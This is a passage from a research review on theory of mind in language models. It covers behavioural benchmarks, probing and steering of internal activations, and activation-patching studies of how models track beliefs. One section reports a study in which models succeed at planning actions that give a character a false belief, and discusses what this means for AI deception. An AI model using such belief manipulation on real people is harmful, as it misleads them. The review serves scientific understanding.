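The two worlds are not quite equivalent, however. Jason can take an apple from a box of apples and oranges and leave the oranges, but he can't watch only the action half of an action romance. If he dislikes romance, he might sensibly wait 90 minutes for a pure action film, whereas with fruit he should open the nearby box. This difference affects two of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires. If a perfectly consistent reasoner saw it this way, its answers in the two worlds would have a correlation of about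 0.8 instead of 1, which is still well above GPT-4o's 0.48 for actions.

The high correlation for beliefs may also be weaker evidence than it seems. When GPT-4o had to infer what Jason believed, the prompt stated what the containers or films really were. If GPT-4o often answered that he believed the truth, which is the error the false-belief task was designed to catch, its answers would match across the two worlds regardless of what he did.

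Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o's consistency by using Bayes' rule, as in inverse planning, to work out which beliefs and desires it should infer from an action if its own predictions were right. They compared these with the ones it did infer. This test does not rely on the two worlds being equivalent. They also tried a more lenient check. If GPT-4o explains Jason's walk to the basket by saying that he dislikes apples, it should predict that walk when told he dislikes them. GPT-4o fell well short of the near-perfect agreement they expected on both checks, in both worlds.

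This is the study's best evidence against a single causal model, because GPT-4o could have passed with a theory of mind unlike ours, as long as it used the same one in both directions. But the researchers tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024, and used the probabilities of its immediate answers. They expected other models to do no better. Models that reason before answering could do better, since they can check whether an explanation predicts the action.

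### From what someone knows to what she will do

The Yale prompts stated Jason's beliefs or asked for them, but in ordinary life people have to notice for themselves that somebody's belief matters. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether models can do this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story comes with three questions, which here are whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, if she pays, whether that is reasonable.

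The stories avoid words that might prompt a model to consider the character's point of view, such as "sees" and "thinks". Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers later added results for newer models.

| Model | Is she aware? (%) | What will she do? (%) | Was it reasonable? (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
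| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

Nearly all of these models correctly answer that Mary is unaware of the mould, yet GPT-5 predicts in about a third of the stories that the character will act as if she knew. The scores in the last column are often far below 50%, so the models can't simply be guessing. GPT-4o seems to judge Mary by the facts in the story rather than by what she knew. Some of this could come from a different reading of the question, since buying mouldy chips is a bad idea whether or not you know about the mould. But the question about what Mary will do next doesn't have this ambiguity.

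In the first column, the right answer is always "no" because the main character in every story lacks the important information. A model that always answered "no" would get a perfect score without tracking what Mary could see. The smallest model tested, Llama-3.2-1B, got 91.8% on this question, while a version three times its size got 62.1%, which suggests that a bias toward one answer affects the scores. The benchmark needs a true-belief control, such as a story in which Mary opens the can and looks inside. Without one, we can't tell how much the near-perfect scores in this column reflect an ability to track what characters know.

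*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, October 2026) reports an extreme result, to which the same caution applies. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the awareness questions correctly but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions. Its average over all three questions was 51.5%, which looks like guessing and hides the difference. Gu and colleagues had reported 88.1% and 38.5% for the same model. The results probably differ because the two teams posed the questions and scored the answers differently. The size of the gap depends on such choices, but the gap is large in both studies.

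### Missing ability or unused ability

Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may lack the reasoning that leads from "Mary doesn't know about the mould" to "Mary will pay". Or it may be able to reason this way but do so only when something prompts it.

Gu and colleagues reminded models of Mary's mental state by showing them the awareness question and their own answer to it. The missing information therefore came from the model itself, whereas Pi and colleagues, in their work on transparent containers, spelled out what Sam could see. With the reminder, Llama-3.1-8B's score on behaviour rose from 28.9% to 63.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement.

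Telling a model to think step by step helped less, raising GPT-4o's score on behaviour only from 49.5% to 62.8%. In one story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox that has a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length that the neighbour, "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake, would keep away and call animal control. This reasoning left out how the neighbour could know about the snake, and more reasoning helps only if it considers who knows what.

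The results on predicting behaviour mostly suggest that models, at least the stronger ones, have an ability to track beliefs that they don't use without a reminder. But noticing that a belief matters is part of the ability, so even a model that does well after a reminder is missing something that people rarely need pointed out. A person who had to be reminded each time that others can't see inside a closed can would have a serious difficulty with theory of mind.

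The results for judgement are mixed. The reminder that worked well for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised Llama-3.1-405B's behaviour score to 89.5%, but raised its judgement score only from 10.0% to 25.8%. Either Llama can't infer from what Mary knows whether she acted reasonably, or it uses "reasonable" in a different sense.

Saxena and colleagues also gave models an answered example, either by putting it in the prompt or by using it to adjust a small set of extra weights just before the test question. In Llama-3.1-8B, the adjustment raised the behaviour score from 28.9% to 37.1% on its own, and to 69.7% when combined with a reminder. With the example in the prompt, the behaviour score was nearly as high, at 66.0%, but the judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. The example seems to have taught the model something narrower than consulting what the character knows, which should have raised both scores.

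The researchers conclude that even if a model improves with help, it may not have had all the necessary knowledge beforehand, since the help may have supplied some of it. They also conclude that a model may have the ability even if it doesn't improve, because a different kind of help might have worked.

### Writing down every belief

A reminder puts one relevant belief into the text. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) instead asked models to list all the relevant beliefs. They scored the lists themselves, whereas other researchers have prompted with a symbolic tracker to improve models' answers.

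In their example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but then write that Bob believes Alice thinks the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see the move, so he should believe that Alice still thinks it is in the box. The model gets Bob's first-order belief right but his second-order belief wrong, and asking only where he will look would not reveal the error.

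In the first stage of the test, a model reads a story and lists the facts in it, what each character believes, and what characters believe about each other's beliefs. The researchers score the list by F1, which combines the share of expected entries that the model found with the share of its own entries that were expected. The best score was 61.63%. In the second stage, the model receives a ready-made list and labels each entry, for example by whether it is true, who has access to the information, and how the character came to believe it. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled 85.95% correctly.

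The *OmniToM* project page gives a lower top score for the first stage, 57.69%, achieved by the open model Gemma 3. Gemma 3 was better at listing beliefs in false-belief stories (72.4%), the kind researchers have tested most, than in stories about hints (45.5%). One of the hardest decisions in the labelling stage was whether a piece of information was private, shared or public, which the observation rule settles in Bolander's logic. The models got this right between 56% and 75% of the time.

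The low score for listing beliefs is hard to interpret because a story can support many true statements about what people believe. Human annotators wrote the answer key for only 21 stories, which the researchers used to choose a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to write the key for the other 895. Another model, GPT-5, judged whether an answer matched the key. A tested model therefore loses marks for listing a correct belief that Claude left out. The difference between the two stages may partly reflect disagreement about which beliefs are worth listing, rather than an inability to track them.

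### Making someone believe something

A model that can use beliefs as well as report them should be able to act so as to give someone a particular belief. In June 2026, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues tested this in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* by reversing the Sally-Anne task. The model is inside the scene and is given a goal. For example, Olivia is in the cafeteria and the laptop is in reception, and the model must make her believe the laptop is in the break room. It can't tell her anything and can only move people and objects or change an object's state.

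To achieve this goal, the model moves Olivia and the laptop to the break room so that she sees the laptop there, then sends her to the cafeteria, and finally moves the laptop to reception. Harder goals involve second-order beliefs or combine up to three of these requirements, which the model must meet at the same time.

Six models attempted 600 tasks, and 40 people attempted 15 each. On the 440 tasks that involved a false belief, GPT-5 succeeded 80% of the time, people 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 48%. People used a visual version, dragging characters between rooms, because pilot participants had done unexpectedly badly with text. The comparison is limited to a small puzzle with fixed rules and to people who were new to it and had passed two practice tasks.

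Everyone did better on tasks that involved only true beliefs. To create a false belief, the model has to control what a character misses as well as what she sees. Slater and colleagues consider the better performance on true beliefs a good sign for safety, because it suggests that models may be better at informing people than at misleading them. This is only mildly reassuring, since the difference was much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model they tested.

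For each task, the models also read a story in which the same goal comes true and answered questions about who believes what. If a model used the same ability to answer questions and to act, it should tend to fail the same tasks in both.

| Model | Success in acting when it answered the questions correctly (%) | Success in acting when it didn't (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 38 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52 | 31 |
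| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 82 | 73 |

The link is weak for all four models and almost absent for GPT-5, which failed the questions on 102 tasks but achieved the same goals by acting in 74 of them. GPT-5 appears to act on beliefs it fails to report, the reverse of the gap in the Mary stories.

However, the two versions involve different events. In the question-answering version, the model has to follow a story that someone else generated. When it acts, it can choose the simplest route to the goal and ignore everything else. A single belief tracker that sometimes lost track of events in long stories could produce the same pattern. A closer test would let the model act and then ask it what each character now believes.

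The 600 tasks were 120 tasks, each presented in five settings, such as a hotel, a hospital and a wedding reception. The settings change the names of the rooms and objects but not the structure of the problem, so they shouldn't affect a system that uses a general procedure. Slater and colleagues report that success rates varied more between settings for the models than for people, and suggest that the models may rely more on associations between words. The models as a group did somewhat better in the hotel and worse at the wedding. The evidence for GPT-5 alone is weak, because with 120 tasks per setting, chance could produce much of its variation.

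The characters in these tasks do as they are told, notice everything in their room and assume nothing about what happens elsewhere. These assumptions are close to the observation rule that Bolander programmed by hand. The test shows that GPT-5 can plan with that rule when the instructions describe it. It does not measure how well GPT-5 would predict people who get suspicious, forget things or refuse to leave the room.

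### Playing against an opponent

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, an August 2026 preprint by Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, used two games that psychologists have long played with people. The study involved 251 people and 2,099 model "agents", which were separate runs of four models.

In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does best by predicting the employer's choice. The employer was a program that learned from the employee's past choices and also allowed for the employee learning from its own. Over 150 rounds, a player could use one of three increasingly sophisticated strategies:

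- repeat whatever has paid off, without considering the employer;
- track how often the employer inspects, and respond to that;
- also anticipate how one's own choices will change what the employer expects.

The researchers fitted a mathematical model of each strategy to the players' choices. The model of the third strategy fitted best for people and for GPT-5, whose average payoffs did not differ significantly. When DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 were given an ordinary prompt, the model of the first strategy fitted their choices best, but it still reproduced them badly because they chose to shirk almost every time.

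In a variant, the researchers asked a model to predict the employer's choice, and this prediction then determined its best move.

| Player | Average payoff per round, ordinary prompt | Average payoff per round, after predicting | Accuracy of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | worse than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | about chance |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | better than chance |
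| GPT-5 | 26.6 | | |
| People | about 27 | | |

The models play much better once something makes them consider the other player. The predictions more likely helped by making the models vary their choices, which makes a player harder for a learning opponent to exploit, than by drawing on an unused ability to anticipate the employer. Across the groups, those that switched more often between working and shirking also earned more. Gemini's payoff rose by more than half although its predictions were wrong more often than right, so it can't have gained by knowing what the employer would do. Only GPT-4.1's improvement came with predictions that were better than guessing.

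The other game was rock-paper-scissors. For the models, letters replaced the usual words. The opponent was a program that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. A level-0 player doesn't consider what the other player is thinking, and a player at each higher level tries to outwit one at the level below. The best reply is to reason exactly one level above the opponent, so a player has to work out the opponent's level.

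GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three opponents. Its scores rose as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's fell slightly. According to the model fitted to the players' choices, GPT-5 mostly reasoned at the right level against every opponent, but people clearly did so only against the simplest one. DeepSeek also adapted to the simplest opponent but did much worse against the others. Asking it for predictions first did not raise its overall score.

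GPT-5 had some advantages over people. It saw a record of the last ten rounds each time it chose and had no time limit, while people had to rely on memory and choose within three seconds. Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that giving people the same record would make the comparison fairer.

The levels of reasoning are also inferences from patterns of choices. The researchers found no statistically reliable link in any group between how often players reasoned at the right level and how high they scored. GPT-5 made the choices one would expect from a player that tracks its opponent's beliefs, but another process could produce the same choices. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's weights, so the researchers could not examine its internal computations to find out.

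## Beliefs decoded from inside neural networks

With an open model such as Mistral-7B, researchers can record the activations while the model reads a story and train a probe on them. The probe might decode a character's belief from them even when the model's answer is wrong.

Much of this work uses BigToM, a collection of stories that follow a common template. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The story has two versions, one in which Noor sees the swap and one in which she doesn't. Both versions state this explicitly, so the model doesn't have to infer what she saw.

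### How a probe works

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained their probes in four steps:

1. Add a statement to the end of each story, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". Label it twice, once for whether Noor would think it true and once for whether an all-knowing reader would.
2. Run the model on the story and statement, and record each attention head's output at the last token. This output is a list of numbers, *x*.
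3. For each head, fit the formula *p* = σ(*w·x* + *b*), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until *p* is close to 1 for statements with the label "true" and close to 0 for the rest.
4. Apply the formula to stories that played no part in the fitting, and count how often it gives the right label.

| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Noor's view | Reader's view |
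|---|---|---|---|
| yes | almond milk | true | true |
| yes | oat milk | false | false |
| no | almond milk | false | true |
| no | oat milk | true | false |

A probe that reads only the facts gets Noor's view right in half of these cases, and so does one that reads only whether she saw the swap, because her view depends on the combination of the two. The formula above is linear, so it can only add up what it reads, and adding these two inputs gets at most three of the four rows right, or 75%. If a linear probe does much better than that, the network has probably already combined the two. This is a good reason to use a linear probe, since a more powerful one could do the combining itself.

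Even a linear probe can fit accidental patterns. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) used probes with up to 16,385 adjustable numbers on the largest model it studied. As a control, it also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels, and these scored no better than chance. This control is weak because no probe, however powerful, can predict random labels on new stories. It mainly detects mistakes such as using the same story for training and testing.

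Their other control is more informative. They reduced the activations to the few directions with the most variation, which makes it much harder for a probe to learn the task on its own, and the probes usually kept most of their accuracy. Running the same probes on an untrained network would be a stricter test, since any success would have to come from the probe and the wording of the stories.

### The reader's view and the character's view

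In Mistral-7B, the best head for the reader's view gave 97.8% accuracy, and heads in many layers did nearly as well. For the character's view, most heads were no better than chance. The best gave 78.3%, averaged over 100 train/test splits of the stories, and the ten best were all in the same layer. Since 78.3% is only just above 75%, it is weak evidence that any single head contains an already computed representation of the character's belief. DeepSeek-7B showed a similar bias towards the reader's view.

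Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to identify which of the table's four rows a case belonged to. The best probe was right 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. However, a linear probe can identify the row from the two separate facts, even if the network never combines them.

Bortoletto and colleagues compared 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families. Their probes used each layer's full list of numbers for the last token instead of the output of single heads. The probes decoded the reader's view with 95% accuracy even from Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million weights. The character's view was harder to decode, with accuracy of about 60% for Pythia-12B and 80% for Llama-2-13B. Llama-2 probably did better because its developers trained it on nearly seven times as much text.

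Accuracy was generally higher for larger models and for models with chat training. Chat training raised accuracy by up to 29 percentage points for the 7-billion-weight Llama-2, putting it ahead of the untuned model almost twice its size, but made little difference at 70 billion weights. It may have raised the smaller model's accuracy without teaching it anything about beliefs. The probe reads the activations at the end of a statement, with no question asked. A model trained to judge what users write may compare the statement with Noor's view at that point, while an untuned model may compute her view only when it has to complete a sentence about her.

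### Changes of wording

A stored belief shouldn't depend on details that have nothing to do with it. Bortoletto and colleagues therefore varied the prompt in four ways:

- They put ten random tokens before the statement.
- They added a second statement, taken from another story.
- They specified that the statement was about the end of the story.
- They spelled out what the character believed at the start.

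Spelling out the initial belief made the character's view easier to decode. The other three changes generally made it harder, including the one about the end of the story, which the researchers had expected to help. Decoding accuracy for the reader's view hardly changed. The unrelated statement lowered it the most, but it stayed around 95%.

The researchers did not test why the two views differ. One plausible reason is that the character's view takes more steps to work out, which gives stray words more to disrupt, and its signal was weaker to begin with. The reader's view requires only comparing the statement with the last thing the story said about the pitcher, and it can be decoded from the first layers. The character's view also depends on whether she saw the swap, and it cannot be decoded until the middle layers. The added statement may also make it unclear which of the two statements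 the model should assess, but that would affect both views.

### Steering along a probe's direction

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information the probes decode by steering it with the probes' weights. A probe's weights *w* define a direction, and moving a head's output along it makes the probe more confident that the statement is true. The researchers chose the heads with the most accurate probes (16 in Mistral) and added a multiple of a direction to their outputs at every token the model wrote. The steered model answered two-option questions about what the characters believed. "Both" is the share of scenarios in which it answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions correctly.

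| Direction added | Mistral: true belief (%) | Mistral: false belief (%) | Mistral: both (%) | DeepSeek: true belief (%) | DeepSeek: false belief (%) | DeepSeek: both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Towards "true for the character" | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Away from "true for the reader" | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
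| Towards "true for the character, false for the reader" | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The direction in the last row doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs and modestly lowered its accuracy on true ones. In DeepSeek, it raised one score and lowered the other, and the share of scenarios in which the model got both right barely changed. A random direction did slightly better on that measure.

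Steering along the direction for the character's view alone is the most direct test of whether the model uses a record of her belief, and it had almost no effect. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the reader's view may have outweighed it. The direction that worked came from the four-way probe, which can succeed by separately detecting that the statement is false and that the character missed the change. Steering along it may work partly by indicating to the model that the character missed something, from which the model then infers her belief.

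Some of Mistral's improvement also had little to do with beliefs. Steering corrected 33 of the 100 false-belief answers. In three of the first nine corrected answers that the researchers list, the unsteered model had already described the belief correctly but put the wrong option letter in front. For example, it correctly wrote that Juan believes his tomatoes are "ripe and perfect", but put this after the letter for the other option.

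Still, the direction did more than disturb the model. It left Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, unchanged, and it improved results on tasks it did not come from. Accuracy in predicting what characters with false beliefs would do next rose from 30% to 40%. The false-belief score on ToMi, a set of stories with a quite different format, rose from 63.8% to 71.0%. A direction that captured only the phrasing of one kind of question would be unlikely to transfer like this.

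Bortoletto and colleagues got larger effects without using probes. They subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from those for right answers, and added the difference to the model's activations as it answered. Llama-2-13B-chat then got both versions right in 91% of scenarios, compared with 47% without steering and 59% when steered with probe directions. The gain in scores is impressive, but the difference between right and wrong answers could capture anything that distinguishes them, not necessarily beliefs.

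*Decomposing Theory of Mind* (Chulo and Joshi, 2026) applied the same method to Gemma-3-4B and measured what else changed in the model. Accuracy on belief questions rose from 32.5% to 46.7%, while activations that the probes linked to perceiving emotion became stronger and those linked to questioning became weaker. Chulo and Joshi conclude that emotional processing produces the improvement, but their measurements show only that accuracy and these activations changed together. The results do confirm that a "belief" direction can carry a good deal besides belief.

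### Video and images

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GridToM, a set of 1,296 short videos with text descriptions. Two agents move between three rooms on a grid, and a closed door blocks an agent's view. Each scene has a true-belief version with the door open and a false-belief version with it closed.

People got both versions right 99.8% of the time. GPT-4o answered every false-belief question correctly but only 6.2% of the true-belief ones, so it almost always treated the agent as mistaken. LLaVA-NeXT-Video, an open model, scored near chance on each type, with 53.2% on true beliefs and 42.8% on false ones, but got both right in only 0.8% of pairs. Independent guessing would have gotten both right in about 25%, so the model must have given the same answer nearly every time, whether the door was open or closed.

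Probes nevertheless decoded the agent's view from many of LLaVA's attention heads, from the middle layers to the last. Steering along the probes' directions raised the share of pairs LLaVA got right to 22.0%. For Qwen2-VL, another open model, the share reportedly rose from 23.6% to 31.2%. The 31.2% figure is inconsistent with the separate scores of 60.4% and 97.4%, which imply that at least 57.8% of pairs were right. The three numbers may come from different steering strengths.

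GridToM's probes are also harder to interpret than those for Noor. Li and colleagues used "correct" to mean both that the model was given the perspective of the right agent and that the statement about the belief was right. A probe could therefore do well partly by detecting which perspective the input gave the model, rather than anything the model worked out about the agent.

### Readable but unused

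Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026), in *CARD*, tested whether a decodable belief affects a model's choice of action. In their game, two agents hold levers that open gates, and a third, the traveller, has to pass through. An agent holding a lever should let go once it has seen the traveller cross. The researchers asked four open vision-language models whether an agent had seen the crossing, whether it knew about the crossing, and whether it should now let go.

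Probes decoded with 78–94% accuracy whether the agent had seen the event, but the models often failed to use this information even when asked about it directly. In InternVL2.5, the probe was 93% accurate, yet the model answered only 2% of the questions correctly when the agent had missed the event. On the question about letting go, all four models always answered "don't release".

Steering also affected the questions differently. In three of the models, adding the belief direction shifted results on the question about seeing by 15 to 41 percentage points, and on the question about knowing by about as much. Results on what to do moved by at most five points. A check on whether better instructions could fix this included twelve prompts, some of which explained the costs or gave examples.

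This resembles the gap Gu and colleagues found between identifying that Mary is unaware of the mould and predicting what she will buy. The network contained the information and could use it to answer the belief question, but not to choose an action. The models may also have misunderstood the game. If a model doesn't treat a crossing as the signal to let go, changing its representation of the crossing won't change its advice. All four models are small, and larger ones may make the connection.

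### What else the probe might be reading

Majumdar and colleagues define "belief" as whether the agent saw the event, so their probes can't distinguish a belief from a record that someone was absent. The probes for Noor's belief do this better, because her absence alone predicts what she believes only half the time. But BigToM's stories usually have only one person who might be mistaken, so the probe would work just as well on an outdated record that the network hadn't linked to Noor.

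Probes for plain truth face a similar difficulty. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether it is true. For example, "The pitcher contains oat milk" may be a more natural ending to a story in which Noor misses the swap.

Steering doesn't remove this problem, because a direction that only correlates with beliefs can also influence answers. Kouwenhoven and colleagues had already shown that a direction for the word "thinks" changes answers about beliefs without encoding what anyone saw. Sahin and colleagues took directions from three kinds of prompt and added them to the same attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B, then tested the model on belief stories. The direction taken from belief stories shifted the model's preference towards the other answer by 20.9 logits, the raw scores that a model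 converts into probabilities. A direction from stories about outdated photographs shifted it by 23.2, and one from Python code in which one variable keeps an old value while another changes shifted it by 15.6. Much of what works as a belief direction may therefore not be specific to beliefs.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out conditions for calling an internal state belief-like, focusing on a model's own beliefs. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against four such conditions. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering reliably changed their behavior, but their internal states were only moderately coherent. The probes for other agents' beliefs score each statement separately, so high accuracy does not rule out that the network sometimes represents Noor as believing that the pitcher holds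 both oat milk and almond milk.

Adding a direction can also push activations to values that the model would never reach by itself. The changed answer then shows what the model can be made to do, which may differ from how it normally answers. Activation patching reduces this risk by copying in activations that the model produced while processing a matched story.

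## Tracing the computation behind false-belief answers

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Researchers can use it to test whether the model follows a proposed algorithm. They work out how each patch should change the model's answer if the proposal is right, then check whether the answer changes that way.

### A patch that makes the model answer "beer"

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used this method on short stories about two people who each prepare a drink. One pair of stories works like this:

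- In the coffee story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee.
- In the tea story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with some other drink.

After each story, the prompt asks what Carla believes the cup contains. The right answers are "coffee" and "tea".

The researchers ran Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on both stories and recorded its activations at the colon after "Answer", where the model produces its reply. They then copied the activations from the tea story into the run on the coffee story, one layer at a time. Under the proposed algorithm, the model works out which drink it needs before it retrieves the drink's name. In earlier layers, the activations at the colon should therefore hold only a label that means "the first drink mentioned", which is tea in the tea story and beer in the coffee story.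 Copying this label into the coffee story should make the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. If the copied activations already contain the word "tea", the model should answer "tea" instead.

The model did this consistently when the researchers patched any layer from 34 to 52. When they patched after layer 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases. Beer is the only other drink in the coffee story, so a patch that merely disrupted the right answer might also have made "beer" more likely. The case for the algorithm therefore depends on further patches at other words, which also had the predicted effects.

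### The lookback mechanism

Prakash and colleagues call the basic operation a lookback. The model makes two copies of a label. It stores one beside a piece of information that it may need later and moves the other to the place in the text where it does need it. The moved copy supplies an attention head's query *q*, and the stored copy supplies the key *k*. When they match, *q·k* is large, so the head gives more weight to the word where the first copy is stored and retrieves the information from it.

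In the coffee story, the algorithm has five steps:

1. The model labels each character, object and drink by its order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer each get the label "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee each get "second".
2. At the word "coffee", the model stores copies of Carla's label and the cup's label beside the coffee's own label. This binds the three together.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the end of the prompt.
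4. Attention heads match these labels with the copies at "coffee" and bring back the drink's label, "second".
5. In later layers, attention heads match that label with the drink it belongs to and bring back the word "coffee".

Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, and the patches show roughly where each kind of information is:

| Information | Where the model holds it | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Order labels of the character and object | At their names in the story | 20–34 |
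| Copies of those labels, with the drink's label | At the drink | 33–38 |
| Order label of the right drink | At the end of the prompt | 34–52 |
| Name of the right drink | At the end of the prompt | after 56 |

Learning this method helps a model because it reads the story before the question. The story doesn't reveal whether the question will be about Carla's cup or Bob's bottle, so it helps to store each drink under labels that any later question can use.

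In one test, the researchers replaced the activations at the characters and objects with those from a story that introduces them in the opposite order. This changes the order labels at their source, so both copies change together and still match. As predicted, the answer did not reliably change. They then repeated the patch while holding the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only the travelling copies changed. The labels for Carla and the cup now matched the ones at "beer", and the model answered "beer". If the patch merely disrupted the model, there would be no obvious reason for it to produce this change only when the stored copies stay the same.

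### When one character can see the other

In these stories, neither character knows what the other is doing. Under the prompt's instructions, the model should answer "unknown" if a character has no belief about a container, so "unknown" is the right answer when the model is asked what Bob believes the cup contains. Another version adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe his, so Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee.

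According to Prakash and colleagues, the model handles this with an extra lookback. It labels the sentence about who can see whom, keeps one copy of the label there and carries another to the words that follow. It then matches the copies to retrieve information about Carla, and answers as if Bob knew what she had done.

To test this, the researchers took activations from a story where one character can see the other and copied them into one where she can't. A successful patch changes the answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Patching the sentence about who can see whom worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, only patching both places at once worked. If the model had made two copies of the label by then but had not yet matched them, changing only one copy would prevent a match, which would explain the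 gap.

It is less clear what information this lookback retrieves. Prakash and colleagues suspect it is the order label of the person being observed. When they stopped attention heads from reading the earlier sentence about that person, the patch worked less often, which fits this. But with only two characters, other kinds of information could produce the same results.

This extra lookback partly replaces the observation rule that Bolander wrote by hand. The prompt also replaces much of it, by stating that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or observe, and by specifying explicitly who can observe whom. The model only has to apply this rule.

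### What the drinks stories leave out

Nobody in the drinks stories has a false belief. Bob may not know what is in the cup, but nobody changes a drink after he has seen it. The model can therefore answer correctly with one record of the facts and a note of who performed or saw each action. The patches show how the model ties facts to people, which it must do to track beliefs, but not how it keeps a false belief separate from the truth.

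Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same steps in Llama-3-70B when they tested it on BigToM, the collection that includes the story of Noor and the oat milk. A patch at the end of the prompt switched the answer from almond milk to oat milk in layers 33 to 51, close to the range for the drinks stories. Patching in activations from stories where the character saw the change also switched the answers in stories where the character missed it, and vice versa. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, because BigToM's stories don't allow all the patches they needed.

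They also found that the directions that hold the labels differ greatly between the two sets of stories, although the labels seem to serve the same function in both. A probe or steering direction from one set might therefore fail on the other, even if the model uses the same algorithm for both.

The researchers analysed only stories that the model had answered correctly, so their account explains only its correct answers. They also chose models that did well on the task. Of the 15 they tried, only Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct got more than 80% right both with and without the sentences about who can see whom, and all three responded to the patches in the same way. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got only 35% right without those sentences and 9% with them, and it may work differently.

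Even the three successful models did not consistently solve three-character stories that depended on who could see whom. A program in Bolander's logic can handle any number of characters, limited only by available computation.

### Where the model chooses between belief and fact

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied cases where a belief conflicts with a fact. A typical text says that Anna believes the cup is blue but that it is really red. The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is…" or "In fact the cup is…".

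The researchers searched the activations for a small set of directions that control the answer, meaning that copying them from another text changes "blue" to that text's colour. Directions found using questions about belief also controlled answers about reality, with about 85–95% of their usual effect in the three main models. The reverse was also true. The model therefore seems to hold the believed colour and the real colour in the same format, which Steele and colleagues call a slot.

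The model selects between belief and fact at the end of the question. The researchers ran it on a text about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour, then copied a small part of the resulting activations into the end of a question about the cup. The model's answer switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, and was never the colour from the other text. The patch therefore transferred the choice of belief over fact, but not the colour. A separate set of directions had the opposite effect.

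They also removed these directions while the model processed a text normally, which avoids the objection that patching might make the model work in an unusual way. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief directions lowered accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, and removing the reality directions lowered accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

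In one model, a probe could still classify the colour word, with perfect accuracy and from that word alone, as coming from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. However, the patches show that the directions controlling the colour do not separate belief from fact there, and that the choice depends on activations at the end of the question. Relying on the probe alone could therefore mislead someone about where the model separates the two.

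Some texts also required the model to infer the belief. In these, Anna and Ben each paint a cup, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Swapping which painter Carol sees changed the model's answer about her belief in about 99% of cases. Directions that control explicitly stated beliefs also largely controlled these inferred ones. The model therefore seems to store both kinds in much the same way, although only inferred beliefs need something like the visibility lookback.

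The texts follow a few fixed templates, and each question is about one person. In companion work, Steele and colleagues report the same arrangement for fiction and for statements about what would have happened or about other times. If so, a belief is one of several contexts in which a model has to set aside present facts, and the model may use many of the same mechanisms for all of them.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python code

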